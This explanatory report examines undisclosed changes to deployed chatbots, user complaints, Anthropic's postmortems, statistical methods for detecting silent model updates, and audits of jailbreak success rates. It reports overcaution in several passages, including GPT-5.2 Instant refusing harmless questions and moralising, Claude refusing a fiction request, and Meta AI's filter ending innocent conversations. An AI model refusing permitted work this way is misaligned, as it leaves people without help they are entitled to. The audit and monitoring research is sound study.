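Fable 5 returned with a newly trained classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say by how much.

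The safety benefit of this change is uncertain. Anthropic said that the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could do the same things. If so, an attacker whose requests were blocked on Fable 5 could get much the same help from other models. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

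Anthropic says it blocks such requests to maintain a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier flags on purpose. Someone who finds a small gap in the filter is then more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model. It may include a developer's request for help finding a crash in their own program, because the same skills can help someone find a flaw to exploit. When the classifier flags that request, it is working as Anthropic intended, even though the developer loses the better model's answer.

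In *Fable is Back*, Alberto called the increase in flagged coding requests "the one clearly backward move" in the redeployment. He argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to be overcautious, because the government can withdraw the product while annoyed users can only complain. The Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls supports his argument, because the department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement. His suggestion that the public might never again get a model stronger than Opus 4.8 for advanced work is much more speculative.

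Some users may also have confused the effects of the new classifier with those of a change in subscription terms made at the same time. On its return, Fable 5 was included in paid subscriptions for one week, for up to half of a user's weekly allowance, and then required extra credits. The original plan had included it for two weeks. Alberto suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. Because of these limits, a subscriber could have used Opus 4.8 more often in July without triggering the new classifier.

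In July, Anthropic described a new classifier, not a new version of the model. Scores on a coding test could still have fallen if the classifier passed more of the tasks to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so few outsiders can have collected a good baseline. Reports of a drop in its BridgeBench benchmark score remain unconfirmed.

### Looser biology filters in August

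Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests. Users could then get Fable 5's help with most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

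To make the change, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish the share of these requests that each version missed. The figures therefore show a large gain in access but not whether safety declined.

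Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. Starting with a crude one gave programmers and lawyers the new model sooner, but people with biology questions got the weaker Opus 4.8 for much of the summer. They were still no worse off than before the launch, when they were already able to use that model.

Professional biologists gained much less from the August update. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then the fallback was the newer Opus 5, which should have reduced the drop in performance when a request was flagged. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with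 looser biology safeguards.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 loosened the filters further, because Artificial Analysis measured fallbacks differently for the two versions. To compare the versions, testers would have to send the same harmless biology and coding requests to both and count the fallbacks.

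## User complaints, and declines that had other causes

Critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard could cite a page in a system card. Most people who complain that a chatbot has changed have only their own impressions as evidence. Some are right that it changed, but they are often wrong about why.

### Grief after an update

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how people react when a provider changes a chatbot they are attached to. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), they collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app. The posts came from the 30 days before and after a major change to each product.

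Replika made its change for safety reasons. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide. According to Landes in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, the company described this as an effort to promote safer interactions.

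About half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes companions that joined in sexual role-play before the update and afterwards replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March Replika's owner, Luka, let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

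GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and flattered users less, but it was a new generation of model and not mainly a safety update.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |
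| Effect size (*d*) for sadness | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Effect size (*d*) for poor mental health | 1.72 | 0.63 |

The effect sizes come from El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?*. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that an earlier analysis of the Replika posts used the share of negative posts per day, so these values probably compare days, not people. A daily average over many posts varies little, so even a moderate shift produces a huge *d* without the typical user having become extremely sad.

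Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reports that a language model sorted the posts by sentiment and emotion, and that two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand. De Freitas acknowledged that the method detects words such as "depressed" and cannot diagnose anyone. He also said that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most and may have fewer friends offline.

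Post counts can also mislead because unhappy people may post more. Suppose a fifth of the posts in a forum are negative and the people who write them start posting twice as often. The negative share becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33 per cent, without anyone changing their mind. That matches the whole rise in the ChatGPT forums. To explain the rise in the Replika forum, unhappy users would have had to post about four times as often, which is harder to believe. The negative share there also stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days. The study is therefore good evidence that the Replika restriction distressed a group of committed users, but weaker evidence about how many ChatGPT users minded the switch to GPT-5.

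The team also surveyed 1,452 people. Active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, a car or any other inanimate thing listed. The distress was therefore a real harm of the restriction, and a test of accuracy or refusals would not detect it. The study did not measure whether fewer minors saw sexual content afterwards, so it can't show whether the benefit justified the harm.

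People also mourn changes other than safety updates. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, a 2023 study of Replika users, found that they had already coined the term "post-update blues" for the days or weeks after a language model update, when their companions spoke differently and forgot things. ChatGPT users also objected to losing the choice of model. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University of 1,482 X posts from the #Keep4o protest. About 27 per cent of the posts showed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent showed dependence on it for work. Posts that described the switch as forced were much more likely to demand rights, though the sample was small. The posts came from only 381 accounts, almost four each,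 so a fairly small group can produce a lot of protest.

### ChatGPT's preachy tone

A few months after people complained that GPT-5 was cold, others complained that GPT-5.2 Instant was smothering. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes Reddit users who felt "infantilized" when they asked for information and ChatGPT told them to take a breath or assured them that they weren't broken. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

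OpenAI agreed with much of this. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, the company said that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely, and could be preachy about sensitive subjects. It said the new model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals" and moralises less before answering.

One of OpenAI's examples was a request for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first refused to help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offered general physics. GPT-5.3 Instant responded with questions about the bow and arrow and started calculating. The example shows what OpenAI meant by a needless refusal, but the company gave no refusal rate for either model, so outsiders can't tell how much the problem shrank.

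It did report that, on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the rate of made-up answers with web search was 26.8 per cent lower than for earlier models, and 19.7 per cent lower without it.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model did worse on average than GPT-5.2 Instant in tests of forbidden content, though better than GPT-5.1 Instant. It regressed on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The main HealthBench score also fell, from 55.4 to 54.1 per cent.

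This looks like the reverse of the trade-off that many users suspect, with OpenAI making the model less cautious and losing some safety. The scores don't prove it, however, because the two models may differ in other ways. The soothing phrases may plausibly come from the training for people in distress that OpenAI introduced in October 2025, but OpenAI has not said so.

Here the complaints told OpenAI something that its published safety scores could not, because those scores count only forbidden content.

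### Why impressions mislead

In *I used to love Claude* (Android Authority, July 2026), a writer complained that Claude had become suspicious and preachy. The writer describes asking for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused, even after the writer explained that it was fiction. When the writer entered the same prompts in a new conversation, Claude accepted them without objection.

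The writer noticed the change some time after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, and suspected that the company had tightened safeguards on all its models to satisfy the government. That's a reasonable guess, but the article gives no count of refusals from before June for comparison. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, still caused few problems, which fits poorly with a general tightening. When the writer deliberately pushed three models a few weeks later, only one of about half a dozen chats met real resistance. Anthropic may have changed something in June and then reversed it, or the writer may have been unlucky.

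Chance alone can give many users the impression that an unchanged chatbot has become stricter. Suppose that a chatbot never changes and refuses one borderline request in ten at random, and that a million people each make ten such requests a month. In any month, about 35 per cent of them will meet no refusals and 7 per cent will meet three or more. About 24,000 people (7 per cent of the 35 per cent) will therefore go from no refusals one month to at least three the next, and they will all have good reason to think the chatbot has become stricter. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, a forum will have 240 complaints that seem to confirm each other, while the 24,000 people who had the opposite experience will probably say nothing.

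A chatbot that has not changed can also seem to get worse because people start giving it harder tasks. A programmer who begins with small scripts may, after a few months of success, hand over whole projects. If the chatbot succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 50 per cent of hard ones, its overall success rate will be 82 per cent when four-fifths of the programmer's tasks are easy, and 66 per cent when only two-fifths are.

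Users' expectations may add to the complaints. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that in 22 per cent of discussions about models, users reported that a companion's personality had drifted within a supposedly stable version. One person wrote that GPT-4o had not been the same since OpenAI took it away and brought it back. Some of these users may have noticed silent updates, while others had just learned that their companion could change overnight and were presumably watching for signs of it.

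### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Complaints still deserve attention. In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, confirmed the decline and traced it to three faults in the systems that run the models. None of the faults was related to safety.

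The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made the error much more frequent, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

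Even 0.8 per cent could ruin the service for a few people, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If 1,000 users sent 100 requests each, 800 requests would go wrong. Spread evenly, those errors would amount to less than one per person, and hardly anyone would notice. With perfectly sticky routing, eight people would get only bad answers, and the other 992 would have no errors to report.

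The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might include a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for about four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. The model calculates a probability for each possible token, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely ones. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug. In late August Anthropic removed the workaround, thinking it had solved the underlying problem. The bug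 affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the second and third faults.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its benchmark scores, which were noisy anyway, barely moved. The compiler bug depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

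### Claude Code in 2026

In a similar case the following spring, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in the software around the model. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026.

| What Anthropic changed | Dates | Why its tests didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to make replies faster | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted |
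| Tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
| Told the model, in the system prompt, to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and usually at most 100 in its final reply | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of tests found no regression, but a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test |

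The bug in the second row made Claude forget why it had done things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic did not say what share of requests any of the three affected. The API was unaffected, so tests run through it would not have shown the problems. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves were not to blame.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Many users suspected that the company was short of computing power and was rationing it. Anthropic said it never intentionally degrades its models. But it had deliberately lowered the default effort, partly to make replies faster and partly to make users' allowances last longer, and had told users about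 the change in the program. Users who suspected that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power were therefore partly right about that change, although Anthropic's account doesn't show that a shortage caused it.

Outside estimates of the decline are hard to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's 3 per cent figure came from one test of one change, so the two figures don't conflict, but without knowing how Kennedy's team measured quality, there is no way to tell how much of the gap is real. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. That one-point difference is between two models, so it isn't evidence of a decline over a month.

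### From a complaint to a cause

The best-known complaint of this kind from ChatGPT's early years was that GPT-4 had become "lazy". In late 2023 many people said that it had begun to leave code unfinished or tell them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied in December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix. In January 2024 it released a new preview version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to finish tasks more reliably. OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause, so people who blamed safety training, cost-cutting or the time of year were guessing.

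Complaints are most useful when they are specific. Anthropic partly credited users who described exactly what had changed, or posted examples that others could reproduce, for the success of both its investigations. A Thai word in the middle of an English answer suggests a fault in the step that picks tokens, whereas "Claude feels dumber" could describe any of the six problems or none. Complaints can also reveal faults that tests miss, as they did in both years. A sudden rise in complaints is a good reason for a provider to check what it changed that day.

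User complaints can't show which change caused a decline. In April 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as a new limit on the length of replies, so a programmer who noticed worse code that week could easily have blamed the new model. Anthropic found the cause by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its tests after each removal.

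## Detecting unannounced changes, and what they do to research

Anthropic could trace Claude Code's decline because it could undo its changes one at a time. Outsiders can only send requests to a model, save the answers and compare them with later ones. Doing this with ordinary tests soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). Their own method costs 14 cents a year for each model. It costs so little because it checks only whether the model has changed, not whether it has become better or worse.

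### Reading a model's probabilities

A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token. A token with a 50 per cent chance has a logprob of about −0.7, and one with a 1 per cent chance has a logprob of about −4.6. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer.

Logprobs can reveal a change that is hard to see in the answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90 to 80 per cent, most answers will still be "yes", but the logprob will drop immediately.

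The method has three steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs. Repeat this several times and average the logprob of each token.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Calculate how far the averages have moved.

The last step uses the formula

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where *a* is a token's average logprob in the earlier sample, *b* is its average in the later one, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. For example, suppose three tokens average −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3 at first and −0.9, −1.2 and −2.6 later. They have moved by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so S is 0.3.

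S is rarely zero, even for an unchanged model, because the provider processes many people's requests together and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. To allow for this, Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test. They repeatedly pool the two samples, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate S. If only 1 per cent of the random splits give an S at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01 and chance is an unlikely explanation.

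Training on one subject usually shifts all of a model's weights a little, so even the prompt "x" can reveal new training about a subject such as violence.

### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used this method for more than four months in 2025 on 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one of ten providers. They queried each endpoint every hour and compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

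This rule is very strict, because an S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. It should produce few false alarms, but it probably missed many smaller updates.

Even so, it flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from seven of the ten providers. That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. All but three affected open models. The company running an open model can compress it, replace it or change the software around it, even though users might expect the model to stay the same.

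Chauvin and colleagues tracked OpenAI's 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. At the average rate they would have found about six, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is reassuring for researchers who use dated OpenAI snapshots through the company's API, but it doesn't show that the ChatGPT app was equally stable. The host matters too, since they did detect a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

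Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers. The method works only with APIs that return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints returned them.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The researchers therefore had no confirmation of any particular change.

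### Comparing samples of text

Where an API returns only text, a tester can compare many answers from two dates or two providers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a method that measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. With A and B as the two sets of answers, it calculates

distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

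Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. The method then works out how often chance alone would produce a distance of 6 or more.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the method had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for changes such as compressing a model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It could also detect extra training on computer code by prompting the model to continue passages from Wikipedia.

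Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and says that he did the work as a Stanford researcher.

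Answers can change in wording without getting worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

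| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of a single token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. Logprob tracking is clearly the cheapest method, but it is only slightly more accurate than the algebra test, and the difference could be chance. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its own paper, probably because many of the changes here were much smaller.

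LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, was hard to detect with all three methods. One step of LoRA training changed a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. Xie and colleagues' safety add-on, which caused no measurable loss of ability in their model, used a version of LoRA. Updates designed to disturb a model as little as possible may therefore be among the hardest to detect.

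### Tests from 2026

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe B3IT, a method that needs no logprobs but still costs little. It sets the temperature to zero, where a model should always choose its most likely token. But for some prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny fluctuations determine which one is chosen. B3IT finds these prompts by trying many short ones three times each and keeping those that get different answers. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same token comes back every time.

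If two tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000. Fifteen one-token answers can therefore be enough to raise a fairly reliable alarm.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to a newer 14-billion-parameter model. This match is evidence that B3IT can detect real changes, though the other seven had no such direct confirmation.

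B3IT found suitable prompts on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints searched. It failed on two Amazon endpoints because Amazon hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the model's first token. The same problem could limit its use on commercial reasoning models.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe Stability Monitor, a service that sends each endpoint 800 short requests per check. It turns the answers into lists of numbers and tests whether their overall pattern has shifted. In a trial on models the team controlled, it detected a new model version, compression and a change of serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The team that built the service also ran the trial, which covered only five kinds of change.

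Other researchers have studied resellers, which offer access to well-known models through their own APIs. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) proposes a cheap test of whether a reseller provides the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a reseller honest, since the test covers only the prompts used. Researchers who use a reseller may therefore be studying a different model from the one they requested.

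### How a test can miss a doubling of refusals

Detecting that a model has changed is much easier than measuring what the change did. Suppose a safety update raises over-refusal from 2 to 4 per cent, so the model refuses 20,000 more of every million harmless requests. A tester sends each version 500 harmless prompts and gets 10 refusals before the update and 20 after.

The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

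√(0.02 × 0.98 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0108

The difference of 0.02 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The tester would have to report no significant change, even though refusals had doubled.

| Harmless prompts per version | Expected refusals, before → after | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 → 10 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 10 → 20 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 100 → 200 | 5.9 |

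XSTest, an over-refusal test, has 250 harmless prompts, so it would usually miss a change of this size. With 500 prompts, a tester would reach the threshold slightly less than half the time. The tester would need about 1,140 prompts per version for an 80 per cent chance of reaching it.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can make a change easier to detect. If the old version refuses ten prompts and the new version refuses those ten plus ten more, all ten changes are toward refusal. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 times. In practice, some refusals will also disappear by chance, so the tester should run each prompt several times.

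A cheap monitor and a large test work best together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking logprobs to detect a change, then investigating more fully. But the tester must also have run the large test before the change, because the old version may no longer be available by the time the change is detected.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm doesn't show why the provider changed something. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A safety update could have set off the same alarm, and only the provider could confirm the cause.

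Some endpoints also vary so much that an alarm is weak evidence of an update. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Moonshot's Kimi K2 model in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version signalled a change, while Moonshot's own version showed none. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to differently configured machines, in which case the alarms would reflect constant variation between machines rather than a series of updates.

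The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed, especially that its safety measures haven't. The letter "x" won't trigger a biology classifier, so a monitor that sent it to Claude Fable 5 would not have detected the change when Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August 2026. The same monitor would have missed the hidden safeguard on AI development requests, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. To detect such changes, a tester needs questions close to what the filter blocks, and sending those regularly could get the tester's account flagged or suspended.

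Rare routing faults are also difficult to catch, because few of a monitor's requests encounter them. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. If the errors were random, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrongly configured server about once every five days, and one odd reply in 125 would hardly have changed its average results.

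Monitoring an API can also miss changes to an app. On three occasions in 2025, Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Monitoring the API would have detected those changes only if the API used the same prompt.

Providers could also evade a monitor by recognising its requests and returning stored answers, though Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than undisclosed updates would. Providers can also obstruct monitoring unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token queries there. Generating 16 tokens an hour would still cost less than $2 a year, and OpenAI's own API still allowed one-token queries.

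### Studies of earlier snapshots

A study's findings about a chatbot may not hold for the next version. Google released a new Gemini model while Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) were working on *Online Harms AI Audit*, which let them compare two versions. They were using a language model to press chatbots for harmful content over conversations of up to 20 turns, and they ran the same 60 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash and its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

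| Successful attacks | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 62% |
| Encouraging a child to self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Bullying a child | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| In English | 57% | 77% |
| In French | 60% | 47% |

The overall result barely changed, but Gemini became more resistant to attacks involving self-harm and less resistant to those involving bullying. A paper on the older version might have reported that language made little difference, which was no longer true one release later. The groups are small, and in 27 per cent of cases across the whole audit, repeated attacks with the same goal succeeded sometimes and failed at other times. Some of these shifts may therefore be due to chance, though probably not all of them.

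An unannounced update causes a worse problem than an announced one, because readers don't know that a study describes an older version of the model. If someone repeats the study and gets a different result, they can't tell whether the original was wrong or the model has changed.

Once a provider withdraws a snapshot, outsiders may have no way to check earlier claims about it. Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the famous result about GPT-4 and prime numbers because OpenAI still offered both the March and June 2023 versions. If OpenAI had already removed the March version, they could have criticised the choice of questions but could not have tested that version on composite numbers.

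Researchers can analyse saved answers in new ways after a company withdraws an endpoint, but they can't use them to find out how the endpoint would have responded to a new question. Gao and colleagues collected text from Anyscale's endpoints before the company withdrew them in August 2024. They also published a dataset of a million model answers.

### When the app and the API differ

Kirgis and colleagues point out that many researchers use APIs because studying chat apps is difficult and costly, although most of the public uses the apps. Steel and colleagues tested both APIs and apps with ten harmful goals, such as planning an attack or encouraging self-harm, and ran each goal up to three times in English and in French.

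Attacks succeeded 62 per cent of the time through ChatGPT's API and 38 per cent of the time in its app. With 60 attacks on each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's extra safeguards in the app, the different models or both could explain it. The API test used GPT-5.3-chat, whereas the app gave the researchers' free account GPT-5.3-mini 93 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 the other 7 per cent.

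Testing GPT-5.3-mini through the API would help separate these explanations, if OpenAI offered it there. The researchers also reached the API through OpenRouter, which might have affected the answers. Their figures are still useful for choosing between the two products as they were in May and June 2026, but don't measure how much the app's safeguards helped.

The other apps did not follow ChatGPT's pattern. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 67 per cent of the time in the app and 62 per cent through the API, a difference small enough to be chance. Attacks on Meta AI, which could be tested only as an app, succeeded just 5 per cent of the time, but its filter ended 87 per cent of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening prompts. This suggests the filter also blocked people with innocent questions on those subjects. Steel and colleagues chose not to measure over-refusal because they think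 competition already discourages it, so their audit can't show how much access Meta's users lost because of the filter.

Apps and APIs also differ in accuracy. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine sets of questions. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other and repeated it five times. On average, the APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and their answers were slightly more consistent. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

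Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the APIs by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing settings such as temperature, but this did not reliably close the gap. The study shows that a score from the API may not hold for the app. It doesn't show that safeguards caused the lower scores, because the researchers could not confirm that each app used exactly the same model as its API.

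### Versions, dates and open models

The practical advice in these studies is mostly to keep better records. Wang and colleagues note that a score depends on the snapshot, the wording of the prompt, the settings, the scoring method and whether the tester used the app or the API. Their paper lists the model names, the subscription plans and the dates they collected each set of answers. Dates matter most when the only name available is an alias, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, which Wang and colleagues used to test GPT-5.3 Instant.

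In research on an app, it also helps to record the model name shown with each answer. Without those names, Steel and colleagues would have attributed a difference to ChatGPT's safeguards when it may have come from the model the app selected.

Several researchers want testing to continue after a study ends. Steel and colleagues recommend repeated independent audits because a single pass is weak evidence when the chatbot can fail on the next attempt. Their audit cost about $42 in API fees, not counting staff time or the computer that ran the attacking model. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose that reports on deployed systems include "update drift", the change in behaviour between versions.

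Open models offer the best protection against a disappearing snapshot, because a researcher can keep a copy of the weights and run it years later. Using an open model through a commercial provider gives up much of this protection. When Together AI redirected requests for the old Mistral model, anyone relying on its service got different weights. Researchers who can't afford to run a large model can compare the provider's answers with those of the published weights, as Gao and colleagues did for less than a dollar per endpoint.

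Open models are better suited to questions about causes, such as whether a particular kind of safety training reduces mathematical ability. They can't replace ChatGPT in a study of what ChatGPT tells teenagers. To study a commercial chatbot, researchers have to test the product itself and record exactly when and how they did it.

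## What providers disclose and what the law requires

Researchers can record which version of a chatbot they tested only if the provider reveals it. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard rating how much AI companies tell the public about changes after release. Most of the companies publish plenty of safety information when they launch a model, but much less when they change it later. California now requires public reports on some modified models and New York soon will, although each company largely decides which of its changes require a report.

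### The Silent Updates Scorecard

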